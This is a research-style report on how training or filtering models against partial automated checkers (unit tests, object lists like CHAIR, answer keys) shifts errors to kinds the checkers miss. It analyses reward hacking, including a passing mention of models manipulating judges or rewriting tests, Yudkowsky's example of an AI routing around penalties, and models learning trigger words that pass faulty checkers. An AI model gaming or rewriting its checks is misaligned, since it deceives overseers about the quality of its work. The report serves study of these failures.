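# How Automated Checkers with Limited Coverage Shift Model Errors to What They Do Not Check

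## What an automated checker covers and what can happen to the errors it misses

A spellchecker is an automated checker that looks up each word of a text in a fixed dictionary and marks the words it does not find. It catches "recieve" but misses any mistake that is also a word. In "the teacher tort us", an example from *Spellcheckers*, it misses "tort", meant as "taught", because a tort is a civil wrong in law. Deleting "tort" from the dictionary would let the spellchecker catch this mistake. But people who type a rare word have usually typed it correctly, so removing rare words would mostly make the spellchecker mark more correct text.

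Developers of AI systems rely on checkers that cover only some errors, such as a list of objects that may appear in a photograph, a list of forbidden words, or a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They use these checkers to train models and to pick or correct outputs. The errors that a checker covers then usually become rarer. Changes in the other errors are harder to predict, and harder to notice because the checker does not detect them.

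College papers allow a rough comparison of errors before and after word processing. *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life* (Lunsford and Lunsford, 2008) compared 877 papers by first-year students with 3,000 from the mid-1980s, when almost all students wrote by hand. In the older sample, spelling errors outnumbered any other kind by three to one. In the newer, word-processed sample, spelling ranked fifth, at 6.5 percent of all errors, and the most common error was using the wrong word. One student who meant "frantic" had apparently accepted the spellchecker's suggestion of "fanatic". The rate of errors other than spelling stayed at about 2.3 per 100 words.

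Wrong-word errors rose from roughly 18 to 34 per 10,000 words, which is consistent with errors shifting from a kind the software catches to a kind it misses, but much of the rise may come from a change in how errors were counted. The newer study counted some wrong prepositions as wrong words, and adding all the older study's preposition errors to its wrong words raises the older figure from 18 to 30. Assignments had also shifted from personal narratives to longer, research-based arguments, which may produce more wrong words with or without a spellchecker.

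### Coverage, wrong acceptances and false alarms

In this report, a *checker* is any automatic procedure that passes, fails or scores a model's output. Its *coverage* is the set of errors it can recognise. Errors in that set are *covered errors*, and all others are *uncovered errors*. A checker has a *closed vocabulary* if its coverage is a fixed list.

Different kinds of checkers cover different errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts checkers by what they compare an output with. An answer checker compares the final answer with a key, so it covers wrong answers but not bad reasoning that reaches a right one. Unit tests cover only the bugs that show up on the tested inputs. Even Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement captures the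 intended problem. When a classifier or a language model acts as the judge, the boundary of its coverage is blurry and undocumented.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the same point as a formula. The true quality of an output depends on many features $z$, and the checker computes a compressed score $e = C(z)$, which is the same for many different outputs. Two image captions that differ only in errors the checker does not cover get identical scores, so the score alone is no reason to prefer the better one.

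Checkers also make two kinds of mistake. A *wrong acceptance* is a wrong output that the checker passes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines it, for an output $c$, as $A(c) = 1$ and $T(c) = 0$, where $A$ is acceptance and $T$ is true correctness. A *false alarm* is a correct output, or a correct part of one, that the checker marks as wrong. Papers on code call a wrong acceptance a "false positive" because they treat a pass as the positive result. People who study spellcheckers use the same term for a false alarm because they treat a detected error as the positive result. To avoid confusion, this report uses "wrong acceptance" and "false alarm" instead.

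Checkers vary widely in how often they reject correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones.

An uncovered error does not always lead to a wrong acceptance. If a program has one bug that the tests catch and another that they miss, the program still fails. A checker can also accept an error that it covers, since a noisy classifier sometimes passes errors of a kind it usually catches. Gupta and Joshi separate a checker's random mistakes, which are unrelated to the particular output, from its systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output. Mistakes caused by gaps in coverage are systematic,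 because a test suite that never exercises a bug misses that bug on every run.

### Four ways a checker puts pressure on a model

**As a reward in training.** The main method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Older methods scored outputs with a second model, trained on human preferences. RLVR puts an automatic check in its place. The model produces an output $y$ for a task $x$, the checker returns a verdict $v(x,y)$, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with good verdicts become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is, on average over outputs,

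$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the second term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting version and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm for this, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of outputs for the same task and gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. An output's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

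Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task and two of them pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If one of the passing programs contains a bug that no test exercises, it still gets +1.73. Gupta and Joshi write that "GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". Once all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the task, even if some of the programs still contain bugs.

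Developers use automated checkers to filter training data. In rejection sampling, they have a model generate many outputs, discard those that fail the check, and train on the rest. Any wrong output that passes the check enters the training set as an example of good work. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out this risk for the data behind reasoning models.

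**As a selector among samples.** Here the model stays as it is. It keeps producing answers until one passes, and the user gets that one. Say a single attempt at a task is correct with probability $p$, a wrong attempt passes with probability $f$, and correct attempts always pass. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $f = 0.1$ this comes to 81 percent. Drawing a thousand samples instead of ten makes it more likely that at least one passes, but the 81 percent stays the same. Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using its original tests to select programs and a much larger test suite to determine which were correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, with any number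 of retries. More recent work, such as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), accepts that the checker is imperfect, measures its errors and uses them to decide how much to rely on it.

A checker can block words while a model is generating text. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) presents such a system for models that describe images. These models often *hallucinate*, meaning they mention objects the image does not contain. When a caption first names an object from a fixed vocabulary, the system asks the same model, in a separate question, whether the image contains that object. It combines the answer with signals from the model's internal activity to rank how risky the mention is. If the mention is among the riskiest, the system deletes the word, bans its spellings and has the model continue from that point. The model's weights do not change, but it has to finish the sentence without that word.

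### Three outcomes and the displacement ratio

Suppose optimization against a checker works, in the sense that covered errors fall. Uncovered errors can then go three ways.

Errors the checker misses may also become less common, because the improvement carries over to them. A model that has learned to attend more closely to images might invent fewer objects of every sort, including those not on the checker's list. In a loose parallel, *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning on data from two mathematics benchmarks improved the model's results on all the benchmarks tested. That result shows transfer between tasks but doesn't establish transfer between kinds of error, which needs separate evidence.

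The errors a checker misses may stay as they were. The number of these errors, called the *residue*, does not change, but they make up a larger share of the errors that remain. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of small code models, is close to this case. Gupta and Joshi report that weak tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on stricter tests, and that wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps.

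Or they may rise. If optimizing against the checker caused the rise, it is *displacement*. A convenient measure, defined for this reference and not standard elsewhere, is the *displacement ratio*: the rise in uncovered errors divided by the fall in covered errors. Write $C_0$ and $C_1$ for the number of covered errors before and after, and $U_0$ and $U_1$ for the uncovered ones. Then

$$D = \frac{U_1 - U_0}{C_0 - C_1}.$$

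A ratio of 0.5 means that one new uncovered error appeared for every two covered errors that went away. Take a model whose outputs start with 100 covered and 50 uncovered errors, and let optimization cut the covered ones to 10:

| | Covered | Uncovered | Total | Uncovered share | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 50 | 150 | 33% | – |
| After: improvement carries over | 10 | 30 | 40 | 75% | −0.22 |
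| After: residue | 10 | 50 | 60 | 83% | 0 |
| After: displacement | 10 | 80 | 90 | 89% | 0.33 |

The uncovered share of errors rises in every row. Residue and displacement necessarily raise it, and here it more than doubles even where uncovered errors fell by two fifths. To keep the share from rising, uncovered errors would have had to fall at least as steeply as covered ones, from 50 to 5. So a report that most of a model's remaining errors are of a kind its checker misses is not evidence of displacement. Showing displacement requires counts of uncovered errors from before and after.

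The total also falls in every row. It falls whenever the ratio is below 1, which in this example means ending with fewer than 140 uncovered errors. Errors can therefore be displaced while the total falls, as happened in Wang and Lai's test of their word-blocking system. The test used 500 images, and a separate AI model judged in two blind runs which objects were really there. Hallucinated objects inside the vocabulary fell from 159 to 0, while those outside it rose from 153 to 210, an increase of 57 with a 95 percent interval of 29 to 85. The total fell from 312 to 210, and the displacement ratio was 57/159, or about 0.36.

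Raw counts like these can make a method look better than it is. The blocked captions also named fewer objects that were in the picture, 4,940 against 5,750. As a share of all objects counted, hallucinations fell from 5.1 to 4.1 percent, a drop of about a fifth, whereas the raw count fell by a third. Differences in length can also distort raw counts. The student papers from 2006 were two and a half times as long as those from the 1980s, so the two samples were comparable only in errors per word. The ratio becomes unstable when covered errors barely fall, because its denominator is then close to zero. The ratio also can't be used to infer cause unless the comparison holds other things fixed, as Wang and Lai do by running one model on the same images with and without the block.

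### How displacement relates to reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares a true reward with a *proxy*, the reward that the designers measure. The pair is *hackable* if some change in behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

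One example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the second is worth twice as much to the owner. This proxy is hackable because the robot can score higher by doing less useful work. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable even though it omits the kitchen, because no choice that scores higher on those two rooms leaves the house worse off overall. Whether incomplete coverage allows hacking or is harmless depends on how much value the check omits.

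*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimization that leaves a model with less true reward than the model it started from. If every error counts equally, the displacement row of the table does not qualify, because errors fall from 150 to 90. But errors rarely count equally. If an uncovered error does $w$ times as much harm as a covered one, optimization makes things worse whenever $wD$ exceeds 1, which for that row means any $w$ above 3. Optimizing against a radiology checker could easily pass that threshold by removing many trivial slips while adding a few missed tumours.

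The definition of displacement doesn't mention motive, so a model can displace errors without cheating. Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking in which a model manipulates its judge or rewrites the tests it has to pass, but displacement can also happen in more ordinary ways. The student who accepted "fanatic" was trying to spell a word. The captioning model in Wang and Lai's experiment received no training and no reward, so it had no reward to hack. When the system removed a word, the model wrote another, and some of the replacements were wrong in a way that the list could not catch.

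## Why optimizing against a partial checker could raise the errors it misses

Optimizing against a partial checker can raise the errors it misses through *substitution*, in which the model replaces an output that the checker blocks with a similar one that it allows. For example, a captioning model that has to finish a sentence without the word "dog" may name another animal, which may also be wrong. Training against a checker can also raise uncovered errors through *reallocation*, in which the model puts less of its limited effort into qualities that earn no reward, and through *selection*, in which wrong outputs that pass become more common because they earn the same reward as right ones. These mechanisms depend on conditions that often don't hold, and uncovered errors may then stay level or fall.

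### Substitution

Software testers noticed part of the pattern decades ago. Beizer (1990), in *Software Testing Techniques*, calls it the "pesticide paradox". Every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that it misses, much as a pesticide leaves the insects that resist it. The same tests also find fewer bugs over time, because programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits to avoid the kinds they know about, and they do this faster when the feedback is better.

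So far this describes residue rather than displacement, because avoiding known bugs doesn't have to create unknown ones. Beizer does explain why new bugs appear, saying that software grows more complex until its makers can barely manage it. Cleaner code lets a team attempt a harder program, which has bugs of its own. But those bugs come from the team's ambition rather than from trading one bug for another.

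In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, the early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers discover that it plans to give people heroin, so they add a large penalty. It then plans to give them cocaine instead. When they penalize every drug on the official schedule, it starts to design one that isn't listed. After further patches, it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each penalty removes one option but leaves the goal that made the option attractive, so the AI next chooses the most similar option that escapes the penalty.

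The same thing can happen without far-sighted planning. In Yudkowsky's other example, a flaw makes a weak chess program keep throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that move, the program may throw the queen onto the left edge, because the flaw is still there.

Yudkowsky's argument has three preconditions. The system must be searching, so that it can find a similar option when one is unavailable. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar options. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition because it has only nine squares, so a programmer who bans the centre can verify that no other square does almost the same job. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul objects that nobody sensible would build an advanced AI to maximize one thing while ruling out bad solutions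 with ad hoc penalties, because the design looks doomed. That may be right about advanced AI, but developers do build narrower systems this way, for example when they put a word filter on a language model.

The effect of a simple filter is easy to calculate. Suppose a model is naming an object in a picture. It gives a 50 percent chance to an object that is on the checker's list but not in the picture, 20 percent to an unlisted object that is also not in the picture, and 30 percent to an object that is in the picture. If the filter bans the listed word and the other chances grow in proportion, the chance of the unlisted error doubles to 40 percent and the chance of the correct word rises to 60 percent. The total chance of an error falls from 70 to 40 percent. The displacement ratio is 20/50, or 0.4.

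When each blocked error gets exactly one replacement, the ratio is the share of replacements that are uncovered errors. That share depends on why the model was wrong. If the model mistook a bush for an animal, banning the word it chose will probably lead it to name another animal. If the right word was its second choice, the ban corrects the mistake.

Some substitutions do no harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved, though later than with an accurate checker.

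### Reallocation of limited effort

Economists have studied how pay schemes shift effort between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In a simplified version of their model, a worker puts effort $t_1$ into a measured task and $t_2$ into an unmeasured one, at a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. The employer pays a rate $\alpha$ for each unit of measured output. The worker may do some of the unmeasured task without extra pay, as many teachers do. What happens to that work when $\alpha$ rises depends on $C_{12}$, the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. Each additional unit of $t_1$ changes $t_2$ by $-C_{12}/C_{22}$,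 where $C_{22}$ is the rate at which the unmeasured task's marginal cost rises with effort. If measurement is exact, the best rate of pay is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the employer's gains from one more unit of effort on each task. The subtracted term is the value of the unmeasured work that the reward displaces. If the tasks compete, $C_{12}$ is positive and the employer should reward the measured task less, perhaps not at all. If doing one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative. Rewarding test scores then increases the unmeasured teaching too, and the employer should pay more than $B_1$.

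The harm is greatest when the tasks draw on the same pool of effort and the unmeasured task is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home-repair contractor whose speed the client can measure but whose attention to detail the client cannot. If the contractor cares only about total hours, even the smallest bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage. The contractor is willing to work some hours without a bonus and, with no reason to prefer either task, can divide those hours as the client wishes.

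*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) treats a language model as if it divided a fixed budget of computation among the qualities of its output. Suppose the model puts effort $x$ into one quality and $y$ into another, with $x+y=100$, and the value of the output is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$. The square roots mean that each additional unit of effort on a quality adds less value than the one before. The best split is (50, 50), which gives a value of 14.1. If a checker measures only $x$, the split that maximizes its score is (100, 0), which lowers the output's value to 10.

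Wang and Huang also allow the checker to influence the model only partly. A weight $\lambda$ goes to the checker's score and $1-\lambda$ to true value. In the example, the model then maximizes $\sqrt{x}+(1-\lambda)\sqrt{y}$, which gives $y/x=(1-\lambda)^2$:

| Weight on the checker, λ | Effort on x | Effort on y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 0.2 | 61 | 39 | 14.06 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
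| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

Weak pressure does little damage. At λ = 0.2, effort on $y$ falls by more than a fifth, but the output loses less than 1 percent of its value. More than four fifths of the total loss comes after λ passes 0.5.

Wang and Huang prove that uncovered qualities get less effort than they would under the ideal split, at least if all qualities respond to effort in the same way. This shortfall, which they call inevitable, is relative to the ideal split, not to the model before training. A model that started at (20, 20), with most of its budget unused, could move to (80, 20) and raise the value from 8.9 to 13.4 without taking any effort from $y$.

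Training may also enlarge the budget, which is one way to represent a skill that generalizes. If it doubled the budget to 200, a model with λ = 0.2 would spend 78 units on $y$, up from 50 under the ideal split of the old budget.

Effort on the covered quality can also improve the uncovered one. Wang and Huang note that reasoning effort may improve both accuracy and coherence. Suppose half of the effort $x$ on the covered quality also counts towards the uncovered one, so that the value is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y+x/2}$. Moving from (50, 50) to (100, 0) now raises the value from 15.7 to 17.1. The output is better overall, although the uncovered quality still declines because its effective effort drops from 75 to 50.

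*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a much more pessimistic result from a similar starting point. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes, and their utility $U$ rises with each one. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and because $C$ also rises with every attribute, more of one eventually means less of another. A robot optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. In the square-root example, $y$ ends at 0.

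Their main theorem gives conditions under which this ends in disaster, meaning that utility eventually falls to any level one cares to name, however low:

- For every utility level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a *compact* set, one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The lower the named level of utility, the lower this attribute's minimum may have to be.
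- The robot optimizes completely, pushing the proxy to its highest possible value, or without limit if there is none.

The square-root example doesn't meet the second condition, since $y$ can't go below 0. Complete optimization always ends at a value of 10, which is a loss for a model that started at (50, 50) but a gain for one that started at (10, 10), where the value is 6.3. So the theorem is a poor guide to tasks in which an uncovered error can do only limited harm, and is more worrying for tasks in which a single uncovered error can be catastrophic.

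Optimization that stops early can also leave people better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a recommendation system whose proxy counts advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. As the system optimizes this proxy, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls.

They also prove that some gains on a proxy are real gains. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, it adds as much to utility as it adds to a suitably chosen proxy. If it can't, small steps still help when the proxy covers the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of the constraint and the robot wastes nothing. For example, shifting effort to $x$ from (20, 80) to (50, 50) raises the value from 13.4 to 14.1, even though $y$ falls throughout. Beyond that point, the checker should switch to $y$. Designers can repeat such steps if they update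 the proxy often and let the robot change the world only slowly between updates. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, which many developers include in RLVR, also limits change, but it doesn't specifically protect the uncovered qualities.

### Selection among outputs that pass

Selection follows from how training assigns credit, so it requires neither a blocked output nor a limited budget. The GRPO advantage of output $i$ is $A_i=(r_i-\mu)/\sigma$, where $r_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

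Suppose three of eight programs are right and five are wrong, but the tests reject only four of the wrong ones. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so the four passing programs get +1 and the four rejected ones get −1. A perfect checker would pass only the three right programs, which would get +1.29, while all five wrong ones would get −0.77. The gap in the tests therefore gives the wrong program that passes a reward of 1 instead of a penalty of 0.77, and reduces the reward for each right program from 1.29 to 1.

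Dr. GRPO, a later variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, does not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages become +0.5 and −0.5, but the wrong program that passes still gets the same advantage as the right ones.

Suppose 40 percent of a model's outputs are right, 10 percent are wrong but accepted, and 50 percent are rejected. If training moves all the weight to accepted outputs and keeps their proportions, 80 percent of outputs end up right and 20 percent wrong but accepted. Uncovered errors have doubled, while total errors have fallen from 60 to 20 percent. The displacement ratio is 10/50, or 0.2. In general, if a share $a$ of outputs is right and a share $b$ is wrong but accepted, the ratio is $b/(a+b)$, the wrong share of accepted outputs. This is below 1 whenever some accepted outputs are right, so this simple kind of selection reduces total errors even as it adds uncovered ones.

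The doubling also depends on counting each output once, as either a covered or an uncovered error. But a rejected program may contain bugs that the tests miss as well as the one they catch. If these hidden bugs are equally common in accepted and rejected programs, shifting probability from rejected to accepted programs leaves their number unchanged, which is residue. If they are more common in rejected programs, because careless code tends to have both kinds of bug, selection reduces them.

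Random mistakes by the checker have a different effect from gaps in its coverage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models RLVR as a kind of natural selection among recurring ways of reasoning. Its key quantity, $J$, is the rate at which the checker accepts right outputs minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. While $J$ is above zero, random mistakes mainly change how long learning takes, not where it ends. A wrong way of reasoning that passes one time in six gets less reward on average than a right one that always passes, so it dies out. In the population above, the checker also accepts a sixth of the wrong outputs, but always the same ones. Those outputs get as much reward as the right ones, so training ends at 80 percent right instead of 100.

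Egashira and colleagues trained models to do sums. With an accurate checker, the models went from about 20 percent correct to about 90 percent. Moderate random noise in the checker slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, accuracy leveled off early. By about step 50, that checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, so there was almost no difference in reward to learn from.

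Other checkers accepted any output that contained a particular word. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy rose but levelled off too low. With "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The simple calculation above can't produce a collapse because it treats every output separately, whereas training strengthens or weakens whole habits. Suppose two outputs in a group of eight contain "python" and a wrong answer, and only one of the other six gets the sum right. The two "python" outputs and the correct one pass and get +1.29 each, while the five failures get −0.77 each. The six outputs without "python", which use step-by-step arithmetic, average −0.43, so training makes that method less likely even though it rewards the one correct sum. Total errors can therefore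 rise as training favors a habit that always passes over a sound method that usually fails.

Egashira and colleagues tested many three-token phrases as triggers to find out which ones were harmful. For each phrase they computed a *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing it would get from a perfect checker. Common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, and common ones with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value became rarer during training, so a gap in coverage may be harmless if the model seldom produces outputs that fall in it and those outputs tend to be worse than the rest.

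The initial rate of wrong acceptances only weakly predicts how training ends. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended worse. Using an accurate checker for one step in ten was enough to undo most of the damage in the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required using it for one step in two.

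### What each mechanism predicts

If substitution causes the new errors, they should appear where the checker blocked something and resemble what it blocked. Outputs in which it blocked nothing should stay the same. In Wang and Lai's caption experiment, the model's weights never changed, but substitution can still explain the rise in errors the checker did not cover because it does not require training.

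Reallocation should appear even in outputs that contain nothing for the checker to block. Qualities the checker doesn't cover should decline more as the reward gains influence, and less when the model has more room, such as a longer limit on its answers. If they don't decline under strong pressure, then probably either the budget wasn't limiting the model or work on the covered qualities also helped the others.

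Errors that grow through selection should already appear among the outputs the checker accepts before training, so developers can look for them by sampling the model many times at that stage. The share of those accepted outputs that are wrong roughly predicts the displacement ratio. A much higher ratio would suggest that the model has learned a behavior that passes the checker more reliably than the intended work does. A ratio near zero would be evidence against selection, as is the finding that small code models trained on weak tests showed no increase in wrong outputs being accepted.

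If the model instead learns a skill that generalizes, the errors the checker does not cover fall during training along with the ones it does, and they fall most where the two kinds have a common cause.

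## Image captions checked against a list of 80 objects

The objects that captioning models hallucinate often suit the scene, such as a fork beside a plate of food. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which became a standard checker for these errors. CHAIR recognises only 80 types of object, so a model can invent guitars and shoes without worsening its score.

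Researchers have since optimized captions against such lists in several ways. Picking the best of several finished captions left errors that the lists don't cover roughly unchanged. Training on the list may have reduced some of these errors, while blocking words during generation increased them.

### How CHAIR scores a caption

The 80 types come from MS COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators outlined and labelled common objects. CHAIR splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. It treats some pairs of words as units, so "hot dog" does not count as a dog.

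CHAIR then compares the objects in the caption with those known to be in the picture, either from the annotators' labels or from captions that people wrote for it. An object that appears in neither source counts as hallucinated. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources, because people use "table" for many things that the annotators did not label as a dining table, and leave many visible objects out of their captions.

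CHAIR has two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

One model in the 2018 study wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a picture without a bench. The caption mentions three listed objects: a person, a cell phone and a bench. One of the three is wrong, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and CHAIRs for this caption is 1. If the caption had also mentioned a nonexistent guitar, both scores would have stayed the same because guitars are not on the list.

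Older metrics mostly measured how closely a caption resembled the human ones. CIDEr, for example, gave the caption with the hallucinated bench 0.87 and a correct caption from another model only 0.54. Rohrbach and colleagues trained five models in two ways, once with standard training and once with reinforcement learning that rewarded a high CIDEr score. Rewarding CIDEr raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object in three models, left it level in one and lowered it in one. In the worst case, the share rose from 8.4 to 13.6 percent while the CIDEr score improved. Optimizing for a metric that barely penalized hallucination therefore often made hallucination more common, even before anyone optimized against CHAIR.

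### What the list misses

*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a checker without a fixed vocabulary. A language model extracts the objects from a caption, and the checker compares their meanings with those of the objects known to be in the picture. Calling a dog a wolf therefore counts as a smaller error than calling it a potato.

The researchers tested how often each checker could identify the hallucinated object in a caption that contained one. On HAT, a set of captions labelled by experts, ALOHa succeeded 20.3 percent of the time and CHAIR 6.7 percent. On nocaps-FOIL, a set of altered captions for pictures with many objects outside COCO's 80 types, ALOHa succeeded 45.2 percent of the time and CHAIR 14.4 percent. ALOHa therefore found about three times as many hallucinated objects as CHAIR on each set. The paper's summary gives the increases as 13.6 and 30.8 percent, but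 these are differences in percentage points.

CHAIR did much better on errors involving objects on its list. In an older set of captions, made by swapping COCO objects for similar ones, it found the wrong object 79 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for ALOHa. A checker with wider coverage can therefore be worse at catching the errors that a narrower one covers. Both checkers also scored low on HAT partly because some captions had wrong verbs or relations, which neither was built to catch.

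Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, made a broader test called OpenCHAIR. They had a language model write captions mentioning varied objects and an image generator make a picture from each. The roughly 5,000 pictures contain about 2,400 types of object, 30 times as many as CHAIR covers. To check a new caption for a picture, a language model uses the original caption to judge whether each object mentioned in the new one would be in the picture.

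Ben-Kish and colleagues also checked more than 400 of each checker's decisions by hand. Across four captioning models, accuracy was 93 to 95 percent for OpenCHAIR and 77 to 90 percent for CHAIR, with real and hallucinated objects weighted equally. Some of CHAIR's mistakes came from its synonyms, which can group different objects under one entry on the list. It treats both "goose" and "duck" as "bird", so a caption that reports a duck passes when the picture shows a goose.

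### Selecting and training against the list

*Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (Petryk, Darrell and colleagues, 2023) uses the list to select captions. The captioning model drafts several captions, and the method, TLC, checks them in order, starting with the most likely. It rejects a draft if the confidence for any COCO object mentioned falls below a threshold. A draft that mentions no COCO objects passes automatically, whatever errors it contains. One version of TLC lowered CHAIRi from 2.0 to 1.4 percent.

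Ben-Kish and colleagues applied a simpler version of TLC to two other captioning models, BLIP and BLIP-2. They compared it with their own method, MOCHa, which uses reinforcement learning without an object list. MOCHa's reward penalises captions that contradict the human ones, and a second term encourages the model to keep enough detail. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Method | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | OpenCHAIR |
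|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | None | 2.3 | 3.5 | 19.2 |
| BLIP | TLC | 1.9 | 2.8 | 19.2 |
| BLIP | MOCHa | 2.1 | 3.1 | 18.3 |
| BLIP-2 | None | 1.7 | 2.6 | 17.0 |
| BLIP-2 | TLC | 1.3 | 2.0 | 17.0 |
| BLIP-2 | MOCHa | 1.4 | 2.3 | 16.6 |

TLC reduced errors on listed objects by more than MOCHa did, but its OpenCHAIR scores did not change. This looks like residue, but the evidence is not clean because OpenCHAIR uses different pictures and mixes listed with unlisted objects. A small rise in errors on unlisted objects could have cancelled out a small fall in errors on listed ones. MOCHa's gains on OpenCHAIR were also modest.

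Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) trained models on CHAIR scores in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*. A model wrote two answers about each picture, and an object detector identified the COCO objects in it. The researchers labeled the answer with the lower CHAIRi as preferred, then used direct preference optimization, a training method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

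They discarded pairs with equal scores, which made up nearly 90 percent of the data and included any pairs that differed only in hallucinations the list did not cover. Any effect on errors outside the list therefore had to be indirect, through tendencies that produce both listed and unlisted errors.

In the strongest setting, the share of captions with a hallucinated object from CHAIR's list fell from 50.6 to 14.4 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images. On AMBER, a benchmark with a longer object list, the model's hallucinations fell from 7.6 to 3.0 percent of the objects mentioned. The two lists overlap, so this improvement could have come entirely from objects that CHAIR covers. But errors outside CHAIR's list can't have exceeded 3.0 percent afterward, so they must have fallen if they originally made up more than two fifths of the 7.6 percent.

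On AMBER, the trained model also mentioned 46.6 percent of the objects it could have mentioned, down from 51.7 percent. A model that has learned to add fewer doubtful objects would probably also invent fewer unlisted ones, which is one way the improvement could carry over to objects outside the list.

### Blocking objects while the model writes

The most direct measurement of displacement in captions comes from CLOSE, Wang and Lai's word-blocking system. It relies on models being better at checking whether an object is in a picture than at leaving absent objects out of a caption. When Wang and Lai asked two models separately about objects they had hallucinated, the models answered that 44 to 62 percent of those objects were not in the picture.

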